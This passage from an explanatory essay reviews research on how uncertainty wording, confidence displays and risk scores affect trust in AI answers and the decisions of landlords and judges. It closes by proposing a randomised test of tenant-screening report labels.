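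In the revised report on Dana, the landlord reads that about 300 of 1,000 tenants missed a payment. This wording is more informative than "30%" because it shows where the number came from, but it may also make him more likely to refuse her. Adding that about 700 paid on time might help, though the clinicians' study did not test that.

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from what appeared to be an AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the engine less often and got more of the questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance.

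Without such cues, readers tend to trust models too much. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed the gap between people's estimates and the model's actual accuracy.

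These experiments used questions with known answers. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to Dana's case by asking people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Showing people the model's confidence as a percentage made them rely on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final judgments were no more accurate, perhaps because they had little information about the person that the model lacked. Similarly, a label showing that a score is uncertain can give a landlord reason to doubt it, but if he has no other information, he has no basis for a better judgment.

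### What judges do with risk scores

Judges have other information and plenty of practice, and risk scores change their decisions less than supporters or critics expected. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits over the following years.

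In Virginia, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores that were meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but there was no clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending overall. One reason was that young defendants score as high risk, and judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. Judges were also considering what punishment a defendant deserved, which the score did not measure.

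The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and colleagues compared about 1,900 cases in which a judge either did or did not receive a risk assessment before deciding on bail. On average, the assessments made little difference to the decisions. The trial does not show whether the warnings that *Loomis* requires at sentencing work, because it did not compare scores that carried a warning with scores that did not.

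A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In 2020, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave 340 judges a description of an imaginary defendant, varying whether he was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one, although the information about risk was the same. Judges may have read it as confirming what they already suspected about each man. A label reading "predicted" might not prevent that.

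The landlord's supplier could test whether its labels affect decisions by randomly giving landlords either the old report or the new one and comparing refusal rates. It would need about 1,500 applicants in each group to detect a fall from 40% to 35%. Asking landlords whether they understood the labels would be cheaper but not enough, because the census experiment suggests that people can read a percentage correctly without making better decisions.
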